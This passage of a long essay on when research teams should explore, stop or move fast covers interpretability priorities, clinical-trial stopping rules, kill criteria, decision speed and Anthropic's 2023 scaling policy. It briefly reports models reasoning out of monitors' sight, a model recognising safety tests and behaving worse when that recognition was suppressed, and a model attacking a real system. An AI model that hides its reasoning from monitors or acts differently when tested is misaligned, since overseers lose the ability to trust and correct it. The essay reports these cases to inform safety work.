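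Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. Anthropic's team long pursued an ambitious version of it, trying to break a neural network into understandable parts and work out how they combine to produce its behaviour. Amodei argued in 2025 that researchers might be able to understand models' inner workings before the models became overwhelmingly powerful. He already saw the work as urgent, and wanted interpretability to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027.

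Lindsey (December 2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now concentrates on research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on some new ways of describing how models think.

Part of the reason is that safety staff need help now. They often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another method is interpretability, which inspects the model's internal activity directly.

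The incidents of 2026 added to the work of Lindsey's team, which helped with Anthropic's assessments because investigators wanted to know what a model had been "thinking" when it attacked a real system. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour in new situations.

Lindsey also writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms, the aim of the old agenda, has proved difficult to reach, whereas translating internal activity into text is working better. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

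Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and would check its progress with experiments. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda gave the example of work at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised that it was taking a safety test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model behaved somewhat worse. They learned something important about the test without first explaining the whole model.

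A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to judging research by how it is expected to help. The commenter argues that this is nearly impossible to predict for the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had the theories. Considering only plans that might work within ten years, which is much longer than Anthropic's limit, would also have created a sense of scarcity and tension.

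The argument holds for some discoveries, but it doesn't help anyone choose between research projects, because supporters of a hopeless idea can make it too. Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded. The ambitious agenda at Anthropic had been running for about five years, as long as a Hughes appointment. A Hughes scientist who changed direction after five years would be using the freedom the institute intended to give.

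The team still does exploratory work. One of the newer projects on Anthropic's research page, training a model to describe its own internal states, was far from certain to succeed. Some of the older kind of work was also still appearing in August, when Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) examined a very small network in detail in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They hoped to learn why the connections inside a network are so hard to read, and their results may not help anyone monitor a large model by 2028. The 18-month limit is the worrying part of the change, because a team that applied it strictly would reject such projects however promising they looked.

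### How much time is left

The case for limiting exploration depends on how long the results would be useful. Ederer and Manso's participants experimented less in the second half of the game. This was sensible, because a better recipe found in round 18 would earn extra money for only two rounds.

Suppose a team's current method produces one unit of useful work a month. The team could instead spend six months looking for a better method, producing nothing meanwhile, with a 20% chance of finding one that is three times as productive. If it fails, it goes back to the old method. After the search, its expected output is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 units a month. If T is the number of months left in which the work matters, and is at least six, the expected gain from searching is

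1.4 × (T − 6) − T = 0.4T − 8.4

The search gains an average of 15.6 units with five years left and 6 with three years left. It breaks even at 21 months and loses an average of 3.6 units with one year left. The chance of success is the same in each case, so a team can reasonably reject a project in 2026 that it would have been right to start in 2021.

But nobody knows how much time is left. If one year and five years are equally likely, the average gain is still 6 units, so a team that plans only for the short case will wrongly cancel the search. The team's work plausibly matters more if time is short, because fewer other people will have had a chance to help, but in this example it would have to matter more than four times as much before the search stopped being worthwhile.

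AI may also make searching faster. If the team could test the same ideas in two months instead of six, it would break even with only seven months left. The same speedup may shorten some of the long-term projects that people often dismiss as pointless because they expect AI to accelerate research dramatically. It only helps if somebody has already worked out which ideas to test.

The two company teams may also be counting on others to keep the long-term work going. In a later experiment, Ederer found that people on ordinary performance pay tried to benefit from other people's exploration without doing their own. Participants did best when their pay rewarded both individual and group success over the long term. AI companies compete with one another, so they are unlikely to arrange such rewards among themselves. A funder could more easily pay a few researchers outside the companies for five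 years or more and let them change projects without asking.

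## Deciding in advance when to stop: clinical trials and product development

A researcher with five years of funding and the freedom to change projects still has to notice when a project isn't working. This is hard for someone who has already spent years on it and staked their reputation on it. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action after bad news, or even to invest more.

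The management scholar Barry Staw ran the best-known experiment on people's tendency to keep investing in their own failing choices in 1976. He asked 240 business students to act as an executive of a company in decline. Half of them chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, and the other half read that somebody else had chosen. All the students then learned how that division had done over the next five years, and split another $20 million between the two. On average, students gave a failing division about $13 million if they had chosen it themselves and a little over $9 million if somebody else had.

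Attempts to replicate Staw's finding have had mixed results. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one mixed result and one failure in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. The failure was Białek and colleagues' *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), in which 365 people simply put more money into more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) partly supported Staw's finding.

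People may stick with a failing project even if they didn't choose it. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, gave business students a case about a company that had launched a new valve for cars. Two years later, the figures showed that the company would earn more by dropping the valve, but 68 of 130 participants (52%) kept it. Whether participants had made the launch decision themselves mattered less than whether they had liked the product at the start. Those who had liked it read the new market figures too optimistically, and when a figure disappointed them, they tended to decide that it was less important. Someone who sets a stopping condition before the launch does so before there are any disappointing figures to play down.

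If a project needs another $100,000 to finish and the result will be worth $300,000, the team should finish it, even if it has already wasted $1 million. But a team can believe for two years that it is one month from finishing. Each month the calculation favours continuing for one more month, much as each week's deadline is a good reason to put off a strategy review, and the team spends two years on work it expected to take a month.

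### A state and a date

In her book *Quit* (2022), Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who writes about decisions, recommends setting kill criteria (conditions for stopping) in advance. According to the podcast Coaching for Leaders, she thinks the best ones contain a state and a date. She also calls them "unlesses", according to an excerpt from the San Diego Union-Tribune's *Do you know when to quit?*, because a person who sets them will stop unless certain things have happened by a certain time.

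The five evaluators from the earlier examples might write, "We'll stop doing short evaluations if they don't seem to be having much impact." This rule is too vague to make them stop, since somebody can always argue that the latest report may yet have an impact. A better version would be, "We'll stop accepting two-week evaluations unless, by 31 December, a developer has changed a safeguard or a release date because of one of our reports." OpenAI's rule for severe alerts has the same form, but uses a limit of 30 minutes instead of a date.

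A clear rule can still fail if people are free to ignore it, including the person who set it. Ted Neward's notes on *Quit* retell Duke's example of an expedition on Mount Everest, whose climbers were supposed to turn back at 1 p.m. wherever they were. At 11:30, three climbers stuck in a queue worked out that they would not reach the summit in time, and went down safely. The leader, Rob Hall, had set the turnaround time himself, but he carried on to the summit and died on the way down, as did four others. One disaster can't show how often turnaround times save lives.

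### Five looks at one trial

Medical researchers have worked out stopping rules in more detail than almost anyone else. In a typical clinical trial, they randomly assign patients to a new treatment or an old one and compare the results. If the new treatment is clearly better, it is wrong to keep giving half the patients the old one. So researchers analyse the data several times during the trial, and each analysis is called a look, as Stata's software manual explains.

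Checking a trial's results repeatedly makes a false positive more likely unless the researchers allow for it. By convention, they call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If two treatments are equally good, a single check at the end will wrongly find a difference in 5% of trials. If the researchers instead check five times at even intervals and stop at the first significant result, the figure rises to about 14%. A manager who checks a project every month and announces success the first time the numbers look good is making the same mistake.

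The solution is to demand stronger evidence at each look, so that the false positives add up to 5% over the whole trial. Researchers measure the evidence with z, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error. For a single look, z has to reach 1.96. In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed boundaries that are very high at first and fall over time. For five looks, the boundary at look k is

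z = 2.04 × √(5/k)

These numbers are easier to understand as deaths. Suppose a trial will enrol 1,000 patients, half on each treatment, and about 30% of the patients die. The table shows how large the difference in deaths between the two groups would have to be to stop the trial at each look.

| Look | Patients so far | z needed | Difference in deaths needed | Difference needed with z = 1.96 every time |
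|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4.56 | 30 | 13 |
| 2 | 400 | 3.23 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 600 | 2.63 | 30 | 22 |
| 4 | 800 | 2.28 | 30 | 25 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.04 | 30 | 28 |

The O'Brien-Fleming rule requires the same difference between the treatments, about 30 deaths, at every look at the data. If the treatments were equally good, a difference that large would be extremely unlikely among the first 200 patients, but among 1,000 it would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The rule therefore stops a trial early only if one treatment is doing far better than the other. Looking early only slightly raises the difference needed at the end, from 28 deaths to 30.

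Course slides from the University of Washington (2023) describe an older, simpler rule that requires a z-statistic of at least 3 at every early look and 1.96 at the end. It is slightly less exact but much easier to remember.

### The people who look

These early results usually go only to an independent data monitoring committee, made up of doctors and statisticians who are not running the trial and have no financial stake in the treatment. At each review, the committee compares the two groups and recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. The company that makes the drug and the doctors treating the patients don't know which group is ahead, so they can't act on an early lead or be discouraged by a poor start.

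A committee may recommend stopping a trial because the treatment is doing harm. In the 1980s doctors often gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with these heartbeats were more likely to die. The University of Washington course uses a trial of these drugs, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, as a case study. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but 63 of the 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The organisers stopped that part of the trial in 1989. A committee generally accepts weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, because more patients could be harmed while the committee waited for conclusive proof.

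Trials also stop for futility, when they have little chance of showing a benefit even if completed. *Predicting clinical trial results based on announcements of interim analyses* reproduces the plan of a trial with 2,632 patients, which scheduled six interim analyses between the second year and the middle of the fifth. At the first, the trial would stop for futility only if patients on the new treatment were clearly doing worse than the comparison group. From the third onwards, it would stop if they were doing worse at all. It is reasonable to give a promising treatment some time early on, but after three years patients on it should be doing at least as well as the comparison group. Stopping for success required much stronger evidence. At the first analysis, the result had to be one that chance would produce less than once in 4,000 trials.

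Futility limits are the closest thing in medicine to a kill criterion, but committees don't have to follow them. Stata's manual describes "nonbinding" futility limits, which researchers calculate so that the overall rate of false positives stays within 5% even if the committee lets a trial continue after crossing one. A committee may have information the rule didn't account for, such as a new side effect, a fault in the data or another trial's results.

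Committees also have discretion over whether to stop a trial when the results are good. During a large set of trials of the heart drug candesartan, the committee saw a striking reduction in deaths early on but let the trials continue. By the end, the reduction had shrunk to about 9%, which could just about have been due to chance. If the committee had stopped early, doctors would have believed that the drug saved far more lives than it probably does.

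### Getting managers to drop a failing product

An organisation deciding whether to end a project rarely has as much data as a trial with a thousand patients. Experiments on product managers are closer to its situation, though they are less rigorous than the mathematics of trials.

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested five ways of getting senior executives to drop a failing product. Neither giving them better information nor having them write their own stopping rule at launch helped much. Committing them at launch to a rule that was already set worked better, and bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop worked slightly better still. No method completely removed the bias towards continuing. Biyalogorsky and colleagues add that some of the participants ignored their own stopping rules.

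*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992), an earlier study, gave more support to targets. It found three methods most effective: making failure less threatening, setting minimum targets that would lead to a change of policy if the project missed them, and judging people by how they decided instead of by the result. Two later experiments by other researchers, the first using materials as close to the original as possible, found no effect from the third method. Making failure less threatening still seems worth trying because it takes so little effort. A former head of Kodak told a class of executives about a project he called "the world's fastest failure", and said he counted a team as a success when it rightly gave up on an idea.

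A stopping rule can make people less willing to stop. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave business students a version of the valve case and told some of them that the product's market share had to be at least 25%. After two years it was 23.75%. Of the students who had the rule, 72.6% kept the product going, compared with 50.8% of those without it. Apparently, the students with the rule saw the result as a near miss, while the others saw it as a failure because they compared it with the company's original, higher goal.

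The 25% rule didn't explicitly require dropping the product if it fell short, which might excuse some of those who kept it. A second experiment made the requirement explicit. The minimum was 10% and the product reached 9.5%, yet 60% of those given the rule still kept it, compared with 42.9% of those with no rule, though this difference could more easily be due to chance. Breaking the rule had no consequences. The participants were students in a classroom, and the results concern only near misses, though those are probably where a team would argue hardest for an exception.

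Where a goal comes from may also matter. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, summarise two experiments in which people escalated their commitment most when they had set the goal themselves, less when somebody else had assigned it, and least when they had inherited it. In their own experiments with innovation managers, published in 2026, the managers' last mistake influenced their next decision. Some who had dropped a promising project too early were more likely to hold on to a failing one later, and some who had held on too long became readier to stop. A rule set in advance gives managers a steadier basis for deciding than their last mistake does.

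A new decision maker may not always be necessary. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented the first investment as a real option, which gave the right to continue later but no obligation to do so. People who had assessed the project this way took later bad news more seriously, and were less likely to stick with a losing project than new decision makers were. A six-person nonprofit with no spare executive to bring in can use this approach by approving the first six months of a project and stating at the start which result would justify the next six.

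### AstraZeneca's success rate

Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. The drug company AstraZeneca reviewed its projects from 2005 to 2010 and published the results in *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014). The review led to a framework of five questions: whether a project had the right biological target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. The company had previously pushed its scientists to move large numbers of drugs forward, which gave them a reason to continue weak projects, but from 2011 it wanted them to look for reasons to stop.

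AstraZeneca got 4% of the drugs it selected for development through the last stage of trials between 2005 and 2010, and 19% between 2012 and 2016, according to The Pharma Letter's *AstraZeneca boasts of quadrupling of R&D productivity at biotech unit* (2018), which notes that the company's own staff wrote the report it covers.

This is a large improvement, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that the questions caused it. Other things changed at the company and in drug research during those years. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) points out that AstraZeneca's drugs had been failing late trials more often than the industry average, so some recovery was likely anyway. Most of the later drugs also used conventional methods against well-established targets, where success is easier.

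A success rate can also rise without any more successes. A company that develops 100 drugs and succeeds with 4 has a success rate of 4%. If it had developed only 21 drugs, including the same 4, its rate would have been 19%. It would have saved a lot of money and spared many patients from pointless trials, but it would not have found any more drugs. If one of the 79 drugs it dropped would have worked, the company would not have found out.

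### What makes a criterion hold

Four things seem to determine whether a kill criterion stops a project or people argue their way out of it. The evaluators' rule about two-week evaluations shows how each might work.

1. A measurable trigger. The evaluators ask each developer to confirm in writing whether a report changed anything, so they don't have to argue about impact in December.
2. A judge who does not gain if the project continues. One of the organisation's board members decides. It also helps to promise the staff other work, so that the project's end doesn't cost anyone a job.
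3. A cost to overriding the rule. Money for the evaluations runs out on 31 December unless the board member releases more and tells the funder why. Continuing then takes effort, and stopping takes none.
4. A stated way to revise the rule. Anyone can propose a change until the end of October, before the year's results are in, and later changes apply only to the following year.

The evidence is strongest for the judge, because both the experiments with executives and clinical trial practice support it. The case for a penalty for overriding is mostly inferred from people who ignored their rules when there was no penalty. Nobody seems to have tested all four together.

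The evaluators also need to choose the trigger with its likely errors in mind, as the designers of a trial do. If a worthwhile programme produces four reports a year and each has a 30% chance of changing something, there is about a 24% chance that none will and the rule will end the programme. If each report has only a 5% chance, the rule will end the programme about 81% of the time. Waiting for eight reports would make it much less likely that a worthwhile programme is stopped, but a nearly useless one would survive more often and for twice as long. The right choice depends on what else the evaluators could do with the time.

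### When the rule itself is wrong

A serious objection to kill criteria is that people set them when they know less than they will later. If 3M had told Spencer Silver in 1968 to drop his weak adhesive unless he found a use for it within two years, Post-it notes might never have existed. The problem is worse in AI, where a test that looks important now may be obsolete within months.

Kill criteria suit some projects better than others, which partly answers the objection. Silver's search cost 3M very little, so the company could afford to let it continue without clear direction. A stopping condition is more useful for a project that takes up half a team or becomes harder to abandon over time. For a commitment as large as Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause development under certain conditions, a stopping rule is much more necessary, and a bad one would do much more damage.

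People can revise a rule without giving in to the pressure it was meant to resist if they separate the power to change the rule from knowledge of the result. The researchers who run a clinical trial may amend its plan partway through, but they haven't seen which treatment is ahead. The committee that has seen the results can only make a recommendation under the existing plan. A small organisation can't keep its results secret from its own staff, so it has to rely on the timing of a revision instead. If the evaluators learn in September that developers usually act on a report months after a release, they have a good reason to count later changes too. But if somebody first suggests this on 30 December, with no changes to report, the board member should apply the old rule.

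## The case for speed: manoeuvre warfare and fast-moving computer firms

All the practices so far take time, and some soldiers and executives think an organisation under pressure would usually do better to spend that time acting. Information goes out of date while people discuss it, so even a careful review can reach a conclusion that no longer fits the situation. Acting also produces new information. A team that tries a new test for a week will learn things about it that no premortem would have revealed. Meanwhile, competitors keep moving while a review is under way. And an organisation that puts off a decision is usually choosing to continue what it already does.

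### Observe, orient, decide, act

The best-known version of the argument comes from John Boyd, a fighter pilot and colonel in the US Air Force, who described a fight as a contest between two cycles. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Being Faster*, a chapter of its tactics manual, sets out the four steps that each side goes through:

1. Observe: look at your own side, the surroundings and the enemy.
2. Orient: form a picture of the situation from what you have seen.
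3. Decide: choose a course of action and turn it into a plan that others can carry out.
4. Act: carry out the plan. This changes the situation, so the cycle starts again.

People call this the OODA loop, after the initials. If one side goes round faster, the other is always responding to a situation that no longer exists, and it falls further behind with every move. One of Boyd's charts, which Slightly East of New (2010) reproduces, adds a psychological effect. The slower side can't form a picture that matches events, so it becomes confused and disorganised. (The website belongs to one of Boyd's former collaborators.)

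The Marine Corps gives the example of air combat over Korea. The Soviet-built MiG-15 climbed and accelerated faster than the American F-86. But the F-86's powered controls let its pilot switch manoeuvres more quickly, and he could see more from his cockpit. American pilots led the MiGs through a series of manoeuvres and gained a little at each change. The Marine Corps says about ten MiGs were shot down for every F-86. Later estimates are much lower, some around two to one, so the story is weaker evidence for quick changes than the Marine Corps's ratio suggests.

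People often reduce Boyd's theory to the claim that the shorter loop always wins, which INFORMS (2010), an operations research association, calls an over-simplification. Boyd left his theory mostly in lecture slides, which probably made it easier to misread. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he was still describing four steps in a line in 1989. He decided a simple circle was inadequate only when he had to draw the loop a few years later.

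In Boyd's mature view, orientation matters most because it shapes what people notice and which options occur to them. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes a fight in which the side with the faster loop misreads the situation and rushes into the position its opponent wanted, leaving the slower side with the initiative. Israel's analysts in 1973 would likewise have done no better by applying their mistaken assumption more quickly.

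Jim Storr, a former British army officer, also objected that armies observe and act continuously and make major decisions only occasionally, so there may be no cycle to get inside. Boyd drew on battles in which smaller forces had beaten larger ones, often by surprising them with sudden changes, but these battles can't show how often a small force moved fast and lost.

### Tempo

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Warfighting*, its basic statement of doctrine, defines tempo as the consistent ability to operate quickly. A force's speed matters relative to the enemy's. In the Falklands in 1982, British soldiers moved slowly, carrying much of their equipment on their backs across difficult ground in terrible weather. But the Argentine troops hardly moved at all once they had taken up their positions, so the British kept the initiative.

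General Charles Krulak, who led the Marine Corps when it issued this doctrine in 1997, credited Boyd with teaching the Marines to use time to their advantage, according to *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*. Officers learn that whoever consistently decides and acts faster gains a large and often decisive advantage, and that they should not wait until they are certain.

Much of the speed comes from letting junior people decide. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves the method to them. When the situation changes, they can act without reporting up the chain and waiting for an order. This depends on a lot of slow preparation. Admiral Nelson spent many evenings with his captains discussing how they would fight different opponents, so in battle they needed few instructions. A small organisation could do something similar. If the five evaluators have already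 agreed that their main purpose is to find faults a developer can still fix, whoever learns on Monday that access will be four days late can decide what to cut without calling a meeting.

The Marine Corps also warns about speed. No unit can operate at its fastest pace indefinitely, so the usual pattern is "fast, slow, fast again", and units need the skill to recover when it will do no harm. Officers should not rush when they have time, as they do in much advance planning. The tactics manual quotes General Patton's distinction between haste and speed, in which troops who attack before anyone has scouted the ground get into action early but finish late. An organisation that hurries for eighteen months without a break isn't following this doctrine, because it leaves out the slow part of the pattern.

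Some of the theory doesn't transfer well to AI safety. Much of the benefit of tempo in war comes from confusing an opponent, and evaluators have no reason to confuse a developer. If all AI companies decide twice as fast, none gains an advantage and all have less time for safety tests. But the theory's simpler point, that information goes out of date while people deliberate, applies to anyone working on AI.

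### Eight computer firms

Boyd's followers also applied his ideas to business. *The OODA Loop and Lean*, from Slightly East of New, describes one example, the contest between Honda and Yamaha. It began in 1981, when Yamaha announced that it would become the world's largest motorcycle maker. Honda, the leader, introduced or replaced 113 models in about eighteen months while Yamaha managed 37, and Yamaha gave up. Honda had also cut its prices and advertised heavily, so it is hard to say how much its speed contributed.

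Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, looked more closely at how companies decide quickly. In 1984 and 1985 she and her colleagues interviewed every member of the top management team at eight makers of microcomputers, and reconstructed one or two major decisions at each. Four firms decided in between six weeks and four months. The other four took between six and 18 months. (The firms' names here are pseudonyms.)

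Eisenhardt found that the fast teams considered more options than the slow ones, and often used more information. Neither the boss's power nor the amount of conflict was clearly linked to speed. The usual view had been that a quick decision needs few options, little information, a powerful boss and little argument.

The fast teams mostly tracked the present. Executives at Zap looked at orders every day and engineering schedules every week, and at Triumph nobody travelled on Mondays because the team spent the day going through sales, schedules and product quality. Omicron, one of the slow firms, spent about six months preparing a forecast of technical trends. When a major decision came up, the fast teams already knew the facts. The Columbia investigators' idea of photographing every shuttle in orbit was similar, since it would have made collecting information routine.

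Fast teams also pursued several options at once. When Zap was running short of cash, it negotiated with several possible partners while preparing to sell shares and arranging bank credit. Its first choice withdrew, so it signed with its second, and the whole process took three months. Presidential spent nine months on a single option and, when that fell through, another five looking for a new one. People find it easier to compare options than to judge one alone. Having several options also makes them less attached to any one, so they are less likely to keep investing in one that is failing.

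Every fast team had at least one experienced person whom the chief executive consulted first, usually someone older with little left to prove. Triumph had nobody like this, so its chief executive hired a 55-year-old consultant he had known for about 15 years. Such an adviser can react quickly to a half-formed idea and give a nervous leader the confidence to act. But an old friend may share the leader's blind spots, so the adviser can't replace a red team.

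All four fast teams tried to settle disagreements by consensus, and if that failed, the chief executive decided, often with the head of the relevant department. At Forefront the executives disagreed about whether to build a new product, extend an old one or do neither. After several meetings the chief executive chose, although some executives still disagreed. Presidential, by contrast, insisted on consensus, which in practice gave everybody a veto. It reached its decision only after several opponents had left the company.

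Finally, fast teams settled practical details along with the strategy. In six weeks Triumph chose a new direction and a new product, scheduled three releases, rewrote its budget and planned for the worst case. Omicron took a year to decide whether to change its strategy and six more months to choose a new one.

The slow teams also made hasty decisions. Alpha's chief executive worked alone on one product idea for most of a year, and his team rejected it less than a month before the annual meeting. With the deadline approaching, he imposed another that nobody had seriously analysed. People in an organisation that takes a year over a decision may therefore feel they are being careful even if they do most of their thinking in the last week.

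The fast firms generally did well. Zap's sales grew by at least 25% a quarter, while Neutron, one of the slow firms, went bankrupt. Omicron replaced its chief executive with a more decisive one, and its sales rose by 50% in his first year.

Eisenhardt called the evidence on performance "tenuous". Healthy companies may decide faster because they have more money and better options. Two of the four fast firms were making losses when she studied them and improved afterwards, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But she drew her conclusions from the same eight firms she used to illustrate them, so the study suggests how speed might help but doesn't test whether it does. She also chose an industry in which falling behind was especially harmful.

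### Speed and room for error

Baum and Wally (2003), in *Strategic decision speed and firm performance*, used a much larger sample of 318 chief executives. They collected data between 1996 and 2000 and found that faster strategic decisions predicted later growth and profit. They measured speed first, so it is less likely that success caused the speed, but good managers may still both decide quickly and run profitable companies for other reasons. The data came from the chief executives themselves, and some of the choices they made for the study were hypothetical.

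Kolev, Dykes and colleagues (2025), in *Fast or Slow*, pooled 127 studies of speed and company performance. The overall effect of decision speed was 0.21. If this is a correlation, as it usually is in such reviews, differences in speed account for only about 4% of the differences in performance. The speed of carrying out decisions had about the same effect. The results varied with the setting and the method.

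*Deciding Fast* (Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, 2020) may explain some of this variation. The researchers studied one strategic decision at each of 117 British firms, asking one manager how quickly the team had decided and another how good the decision was. In fast-changing markets, faster decisions tended to be better when there was plenty of money and room to grow, and worse when resources were scarce. Shepherd and colleagues argue that a company with money to spare can correct a mistake that a poorer company might not be able to.

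They also cite two earlier studies with unfavourable results. In one, new companies that decided fast were less likely to survive. In the other, a company got caught in a cycle of ever quicker decisions that ended in bankruptcy. Their own study observed medium-sized firms at only one point in time, so it can't show that speed caused the good or bad decisions. But a nonprofit funded by one-year grants in a rapidly changing field looks more like the fast-deciding firms that failed.

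### Two rules of proportion

The US Army teaches commanders to use no more than a third of the available time for planning and to leave the rest to subordinates, who have to make their own plans. If a battalion has twelve hours before an attack, its commander takes four. Each company commander takes a third of the remaining eight hours, and each platoon leader takes a third of what is left, so the squads get about three and a half hours to prepare. If each leader took half, the squads would get an hour and a half.

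The rule makes senior people notice that their planning uses up time their subordinates need. If the managers of an AI safety organisation spend six weeks of a two-month project choosing the perfect research question, the researchers have only two weeks left to do the work. The Army doesn't claim that a third is exactly right. Commanders also send out early warnings so that others can begin before the plan is complete.

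Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, gave another rule in his 2015 letter to shareholders. He thought organisations should decide slowly and consult widely when a decision can't be reversed, which he called a one-way door. Most decisions are two-way doors, and he thought a capable person or small group should make these quickly. Large companies tend to use the slow process for everything, which makes them timid. Bezos added that companies that habitually rush through one-way doors probably fail before they get large. Looking only at large companies would therefore make speed seem safer than it is.

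Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is a one-way door because anyone can keep a copy. Offering the model as an online service is closer to a two-way door. The company can withdraw the service, but it can't undo any harm the model has already helped someone do.

### What a two-week review is worth

Suppose the evaluators have to choose between two plans for the year. The right plan is worth 100 units and the wrong one nothing. If they choose today, they have a 60% chance of being right. A two-week review, during which other work stops, would raise this to 75%. The review is therefore worth

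(0.75 − 0.60) × 100 = 15

The two-week review is worthwhile only if the delay loses less than 15 units of value, or 7.5 a week. In an ordinary year, starting a week late loses about a fiftieth of the plan's value, or 2 units, so the review is easily worthwhile. If the work matters only until a model's release in five weeks, each week of delay loses about 20 units, and the team should start now.

That calculation applies only if a team that picks the wrong plan is stuck with it. If the team can notice the mistake, switch, and still get 80 units, acting today is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92, and acting after the review is worth 95 before subtracting any loss from the delay. If the wrong plan does lasting damage, the review is worth much more.

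| What happens if the plan is wrong | Value of the wrong plan | Gain from the review | Waiting pays if a week costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team switches to the other plan | 80 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Nothing comes of the work | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| It does lasting damage | −100 | 30 | 15 |

If delay loses 2 a week, the team should skip the review when it can easily switch plans, and hold it in the other two cases. But people often fail to change their minds even when they can, as in the car valve experiment. If the team would switch only half the time, the wrong plan is worth 40 on average and the break-even loss rises to 4.5 a week, so the review is worth holding. A kill criterion can therefore justify a faster start, because it makes the team more likely to abandon a wrong plan.

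The team could also hold a shorter review. Suppose two days of discussion would raise the chance of choosing correctly to 70%. The remaining eight working days would add only five percentage points. If a wrong plan is worth nothing, those extra days are worthwhile only if a week's delay loses less than about 3.1 in value. An organisation in a hurry should usually try shortening a review before cancelling it.

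The improvement of 15 points is the least reliable figure, because nobody seems to have measured how much a strategy review raises an organisation's chance of choosing well. If the true figure is three points, the review is worth a fifth as much. A review is also worth less when there is less time left to use its result, as is a search for a better method.

### Short timelines in AI safety

Many people in AI safety believe that delay has become much more harmful. Early in 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the field was probably entering "crunch time". AI was improving faster than expected, a Chinese company had come close to the American leaders at lower cost, and the United States had a new government. The writer thought these changes had made many existing strategies for governing AI obsolete, and that people should heavily discount plans needing several years of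 work. The writer also argued that even a 30% chance of having less than four years might justify prioritising those years.

The post was a quick summary, and the writer expected to revise many of its opinions. It recommended, among other things, taking a job at a leading AI company, because outsiders would lose access to the best models. A reader replied that the past year's evidence suggested otherwise, since freely available models had moved closer to the best ones and researchers inside the companies mostly seemed worse placed to do research than those outside. The writer accepted part of this but still expected insiders to matter most once AI approached human ability. Boyd would have called this a disagreement about orientation. If the reader was right, people who quickly took company jobs would have made the wrong choice.

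At about the same time, a safety researcher asked what to tell an AI company that expected to build human-level AI by 2027 and would accept at most three months of delay. He thought it was becoming irresponsible for companies to continue without a clear plan, and offered a rough one for others to improve. One reader objected that he had assumed governments would not act in time, and that a plan built around government action would look very different. The researcher said he would like to see somebody write that plan. It would have given the field two options to compare, as Eisenhardt's fast teams had.

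Another reader thought the plan exaggerated the danger by implying that omitting any essential part would very probably lead to catastrophe. The researcher agreed to say instead that without those parts, the risk would be higher than he thought humanity should accept. Publishing early did little harm because he could correct a forum post within days.

His plan also gave a good reason to decide some things early. Protecting a model from theft can take years of preparation, so a company that waits until the danger is obvious will be too late. Monitoring was easier to start. He wanted every leading company to have a team building automated monitors for its models' reasoning and actions, and he thought nobody had tried very hard to make them work. About a year and a half later, the incidents of July 2026 exposed gaps in monitoring at both OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. Trying a simple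 monitor was a two-way door, since anyone who found it useless could have switched it off.

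## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish conditions under which it would stop making its models more capable. It dropped the promise in February 2026, but nine months later it delayed training a model anyway. Every version of the promise is public, so it is a good case for studying how competition affects a stopping condition.

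### The 2023 policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) covered catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths, that an AI model could directly cause and that would not happen without it. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A program that only plays chess is at level 1. Level 2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level.

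A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. It would also reach level 3 if it passed half the tasks in a test of whether it could survive and copy itself without human help.

At each level, Anthropic had to protect a model's weights from theft before training it and have measures against misuse before releasing it. If the company became able to build a model before it could meet these requirements, it would "pause the scaling" or delay the release. For example, if tests in March had shown that a model in training was about to reach level 3, and the security team needed until June to put the required protections in place, Anthropic would have paused training until June.

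Anthropic had not yet worked out level 4, a task it compared to building an aeroplane while flying it. It promised to define the tests for level 4 before it trained any level 3 model. It added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

### The escape clause

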